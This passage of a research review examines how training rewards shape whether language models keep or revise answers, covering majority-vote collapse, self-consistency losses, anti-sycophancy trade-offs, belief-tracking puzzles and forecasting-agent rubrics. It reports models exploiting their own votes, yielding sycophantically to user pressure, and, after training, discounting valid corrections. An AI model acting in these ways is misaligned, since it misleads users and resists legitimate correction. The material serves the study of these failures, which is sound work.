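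*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training with a majority-vote reward pushes the probability of the model's likeliest answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. In a vote among 64 replies, the wrong answer wins about 95% of the time, so training nearly always rewards the mistake. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that even without such training, voting lowered small models' accuracy on most of the hard science problems tested.

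Majority-vote training can help at first, when the model's most likely answer is often right. Performance can then collapse as the model learns to exploit its own votes, according to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026). *From the Inside Out* (2026) found that when Qwen2.5-7B was trained on competition mathematics, agreement rose much faster with majority-vote training than with training on the true answers, but accuracy did not rise to match. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), a smaller model came to answer 64 different multiple-choice questions mostly with the same letter.

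The equivalent for a forecaster would be a reward for matching last week's forecast, and the central-bank model could get the full reward by answering 0.40 every week.

### Settling on its own past answers

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, train models for agreement between their earlier and later answers to one question. They first measure how much the answers drift:

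1. The prompt contains a multiple-choice question and tells the model to write a long list of answers, one letter per line, choosing each option as often as the model considers it likely.
2. At each line, the researchers read off the exact probability that the model gives each letter.
3. The model continues the list with its earlier letters in view.
4. The researchers repeat this many times and average the probabilities at each line.

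The letters are the model's own samples and add no new information, so under the martingale property the average probabilities should be the same at line 10 as at line 1. When Llama 3.1 8B answered a question from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the averages drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. The prompt also told the model to ignore its earlier letters, so some of the drift may be a failure to follow instructions.

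The researchers reduced the drift in two ways. One was to ask the question in the ordinary way up to five times and put those "seed answers" at the start of the list. The other was to fine-tune the model with a self-consistency loss:

L = H(p_later, p_earlier)

Here p_earlier and p_later are the model's average probabilities at two points in the list, and H is the cross-entropy. Training holds p_later fixed and adjusts the model to bring p_earlier closer to it. The formula doesn't use the right answer. Each method reduced drift, and combining them worked best.

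These are Llama's results on 200 CommonsenseQA questions. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and the share of its answers that are right. The Brier score adds up the errors for all five options, as in Forecast-Dojo.

| How the model answered | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the ordinary way | 78.0% | 0.107 | 0.345 |
| List, no seed answers | 50.0% | 0.127 | 0.643 |
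| List, five seed answers | 78.0% | 0.197 | 0.432 |
| After training, five seed answers | 77.0% | 0.067 | 0.330 |

The list format lowered accuracy from 78% to 50%, and the seed answers only restored it. The seed answers also reduced the drift but made calibration worse. Training with seed answers gave better calibration than ordinary questions, and this also held for Llama on the two other benchmarks. The evidence from a second model, OLMo-3-7B, is weaker. After training, its Brier score was slightly worse than with ordinary questions on two benchmarks (0.718 compared with 0.693, and 0.421 compared with 0.417). The scores on the third are hard to trust because the paper lists identical values for two methods.

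Kim, Lee and colleagues acknowledge that less drift doesn't guarantee good calibration, and that their method stabilizes beliefs whether or not they are true.

Settling in this way also differs from responding well to evidence. Giving the central-bank model five of its own earlier answers provides information about its usual answers, but no new information about the economy. A jobs report is informative because its contents depend on how many people found work. The self-consistency loss never involves such a report, so a model could minimize the loss and still not adjust its answers to the news. The researchers didn't test whether their trained models became harder to correct, which would be a natural next experiment.

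### Resisting pressure can weaken correction

There is direct evidence of such a side effect from attempts to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users regardless of the evidence. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, separate two kinds of flip:

- Unsupported yielding: the model first answers correctly, the user suggests a wrong answer and asks "Are you sure?", and the model switches to a wrong answer.
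- Rational updating: the model first answers wrongly, a reference note supplies evidence for the right answer, and the model switches to it.

Before any training, Llama 3.1 8B yielded on 70.5% of the answers that were right at first and updated on 60.7% of those that were wrong, averaged over four datasets.

The researchers then trained the model on pairs of replies, with one marked as better. Some pairs rewarded keeping a right answer under pressure, and others rewarded accepting evidence. Each cell below gives the change in yielding, then the change in updating, in percentage points. Ideally, the first number is negative and the second is positive.

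| Training goal | Fact-checking | Obscure facts | Algebra | Common misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resist pressure | −32.9, −53.7 | −41.9, +9.6 | −25.9, −18.3 | −26.6, +0.1 |
| Accept evidence | +4.2, −12.5 | −26.4, +11.5 | +11.7, +15.0 | +20.7, +7.8 |
| Both | −26.4, +0.9 | −46.9, +13.5 | +11.1, +7.3 | −20.8, +11.9 |

The danger is clearest in fact-checking, where training the model to resist pressure cut the share of corrections it accepted from about 80% to about 25%. A developer who measured only how often the model yielded to pressure would have called this a success. On obscure facts, however, the same training made the model yield less often and accept more corrections, so the side effect isn't inevitable.

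The model trained to resist pressure may have learned to discount anything a user says. On algebra, the training lowered updating by 18.3 points when the note was a reference, but by 53.2 points in a second version of the test, where the user presented the same note as a personal opinion.

Across four models and four datasets, training to resist pressure reduced yielding in 12 of the 16 model-dataset combinations. In 9 of those 12, updating got worse in at least one version of the test. Some of these losses are tiny, such as a drop of 3.0 points, or about two questions. Training models both to resist pressure and to update left a trade-off in 7 of the 16 combinations.

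Ma and colleagues also looked inside the models for an explanation. They listed the 50 neurons most involved in each behavior and found that the two lists shared 38% to 90% of their entries, far more than chance would produce. This overlap may overstate the connection because they compared both behaviors with a conversation that had no second message. The shared neurons may partly reflect the arrival of any second message. A neutral one, such as "Thank you", would have been a better baseline.

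The trade-off may also be weaker in models that reason before answering. According to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), when a model can't finish its reasoning, yielding and self-correction behave like a single tendency to change the answer. When the model has enough room to reason, they become distinct tendencies, and self-correction becomes the larger effect.

Better-designed rewards can help too. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin (2026) reduced sycophancy on every measure in five models by using separate reward terms for resisting pressure and for responding to evidence. The training presents the same question with and without pressure and with two opposing sets of evidence, so a model can't do well by always holding its position.

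### Rewarding the right belief after every message

Xu, Xu and colleagues could use a single formula to reward both holding and revising, because a program can supply the right answer at every point in their puzzles. Their benchmark, BeliefTrack, contains the rule puzzles described earlier and a second set in which the model works out which faults in an electrical circuit would explain a series of readings. In both sets, the model lists every possibility that the evidence still allows. The reward is the overlap between its list and the correct one, calculated in the same way as the overlap of reasons between two replies.

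This reward discourages several of the habits in the first table. If only one of ten rules remains possible, a model that hedges by listing all ten earns 0.1. Repeating the previous list earns the full reward if the new clue is redundant, but not if a correction has changed which rules are possible. The training included both situations.

The table gives failure rates for Qwen3.5-9B on the rule puzzles. As before, a test counts as failed if any of three attempts fails.

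| Version of the model | Failed Stay | Failed Update | Failed Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47% | 60% | 84% |
| With instructions on tracking evidence | 49% | 69% | 81% |
| Trained on circuit puzzles | 31% | 34% | 42% |
| Trained on rule puzzles | 6% | 8% | 19% |

Prompting the models to keep a list of valid evidence, ignore everything else and restore possibilities after a correction helped the older model, Qwen2.5-7B, but barely helped the newer one. Training worked much better, reducing failure rates by 70.9% on average across both models and both kinds of puzzle.

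Training on circuits also improved the model's performance on rules, so it had learned something more general than the solutions to particular puzzles. It also got better at ignoring irrelevant material, even though its training included none. Its scores on general tests of mathematics and knowledge hardly changed.

When Xu and colleagues trained the model on rule puzzles and rewarded only perfect lists, its average failure rate across both kinds of puzzle fell from 65.3% to 31.1%. With the overlap reward, which gives partial credit, the rate fell to 18.1%.

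Forecasting questions have no such answer key. The puzzles also clearly separate evidence from noise, which real conversations don't. The researchers warn that a model trained this way could filter out too much, including legitimate feedback from users.

### Rewarding well-kept forecasting notes

*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* applies a similar idea to real questions, using a judge instead of the program. Its forecasting agent, DeepForecaster, searches the web in stages. At the end of each stage, it can write down its current probabilities and reasons, the evidence so far, its past searches and what to look for next. The system then deletes the raw search results, and the agent continues from these notes.

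A language model rates every stage without access to the outcome. It scores up to fifteen items from 0 to 2, covering the search, evidence, reasoning, probabilities and notes. The reward is based on the average. Serious violations, such as invented facts or notes that distort the evidence, receive −1 instead.

One item scores how the agent updates its forecast. An agent that keeps its forecast can get full marks if it has found nothing relevant and has a defensible basis for its number. If it changes the forecast, the direction and size of the change must fit the evidence. Another item penalizes notes that overstate the evidence, since such notes can preserve a mistake when they are carried from one date to the next.

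The researchers trained two versions with different reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, and compared the Brier scores of the first and last probabilities in each agent's notes:

| Questions | PPO, first | PPO, last | GRPO, first | GRPO, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench (229) | 0.200 | 0.160 | 0.176 | 0.183 |
| FutureX (53) | 0.153 | 0.133 | 0.121 | 0.116 |
| Polymarket (126) | 0.177 | 0.147 | 0.187 | 0.153 |

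Forecasts improved in five of the six comparisons. In the sixth, the GRPO version's average confidence rose from 69.8% to 74.9% while its accuracy got slightly worse.

These improvements don't show that the reward taught the agent to update well, because an agent that searches for longer also finds more evidence. The paper doesn't give the same first-to-last comparison for the untrained model. Final scores on the Polymarket questions are more informative:

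- the original model, Qwen3.6: 0.221
- the same model with the note-taking system: 0.193
- after training on examples of good note-taking: 0.162
- after training with the judge's rewards: 0.147 (PPO) or 0.160 (GRPO).

Most of the gain on these questions came before training with the judge's rewards began. On ForecastBench, the rewards seem to have mattered more, at least with PPO, where the score improved from 0.192 to 0.151 (lower is better).

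The agent could also see market prices and used them in two of the paper's examples. In one, it first gave Airbnb's share price a 98% chance of reaching $188 in a certain week because it had found a high of $189.33. It then noticed that the high might have come before the period that counted, saw a market price that favored "no", and lowered its forecast in steps to 45%. The share price didn't reach $188. A count of changes would penalize this sensible revision, but it's unclear how much of it came from reading the rules and how much from the market.

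The judge's criteria also may not lead to more accurate forecasts. Before building the system, the researchers checked 150 forecasting runs by other agents for errors such as overstated evidence and unsupported updates. Runs with errors predicted the outcome correctly about as often as runs without them. The researchers conclude that outcomes are a poor guide to reasoning quality, but the result could also mean that these errors have little effect on accuracy.

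### Which training signals reward revision?

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) trains models to give the same answer to a question whether or not the user mentions preferring a wrong option. This is reasonable because a preference isn't evidence, but the sycophancy results suggest that developers should check whether a model trained this way still accepts corrections.

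Training a model for accuracy can also make it more consistent. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) applied the checks by Paleka and colleagues to an 8-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning for forecasting. The profit a trader could make from the model's inconsistencies fell by 15% overall, although the model became less consistent on the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* also found that training with a proper scoring rule made a model's responses to pairs of findings more consistent.

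| Training signal | Can a model that never changes its answer get full marks? | Does it reward revising on evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with its other answers | Yes | No |
| Self-consistency loss | Yes | No |
| Same answer with and without a user's opinion | Yes | No |
| Separate rewards for resisting pressure and using evidence | No | Yes |
| Overlap with the correct list of possibilities | No | Yes |
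| A judge's rating of each update | Only if the judge sees no reason to revise | Yes, if the judge is right |
| Accuracy once the outcome is known | Only if its first answer was perfect | Indirectly |

### A paired test

A test that is hard to game must score both stability and revision on the same questions. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) comes close with a benchmark that asks a model each question under six conditions, including false claims from a user, information that conflicts with the model's first answer, and both at once. The paper's method reduces the model's attention to the user's pressure and increases its attention to the information. Compared with the best alternative, it reduced yielding to pressure by 18.8 percentage points and increased correct updating in the combined condition by 5.5 points, so a model can improve at both.

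For forecasts, an analyst could test the central-bank model like this, with its date 1 forecast and rationale in every prompt:

1. Ask for a new forecast 20 times with only the date 1 evidence, and average the answers.
2. Add an irrelevant news story and ask 20 more times.
3. Replace the story with a weak jobs report of the same length and ask 20 more times.
4. Replace that with a strong jobs report and ask 20 more times.

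If single answers have a standard deviation of 0.10, the difference between two averages of 20 answers has a standard deviation of about 0.03, so a change of more than 0.06 is unlikely to be chance. The model passes the stability half of the test if the irrelevant story moves its average by less than 0.06. It passes the revision half if the weak report raises the average and the strong report lowers it, each by more than 0.06. The analyst would repeat this for several hundred questions, using evidence that reviewers agree should matter.

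Averaging the two pass rates would be a mistake, as these invented results show:

| Model | Stability | Revision | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes its forecast | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Reacts to every story | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Trained only to resist pressure | 95% | 25% | 60% | 25% |
| Revises on evidence | 90% | 80% | 85% | 80% |

Scoring a model by the lower of the two rates gives it no credit for doing well on only one. The analyst can also score the rationales from the same prompts by checking that the irrelevant story leaves the reasons unchanged and that each jobs report changes the reason about jobs. This would catch a model that changes its number but repeats its old rationale.

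The test checks only the direction of a revision, so a model that overreacts to both jobs reports would still pass. Puzzles with known odds can measure whether updates are the right size, and Brier scores on resolved questions can show how accurate the forecasts are. If developers start training on the paired test, they should keep some kinds of evidence out of the training data, as Xu, Xu and colleagues did when they trained a model on circuits and tested it on puzzles about rules.
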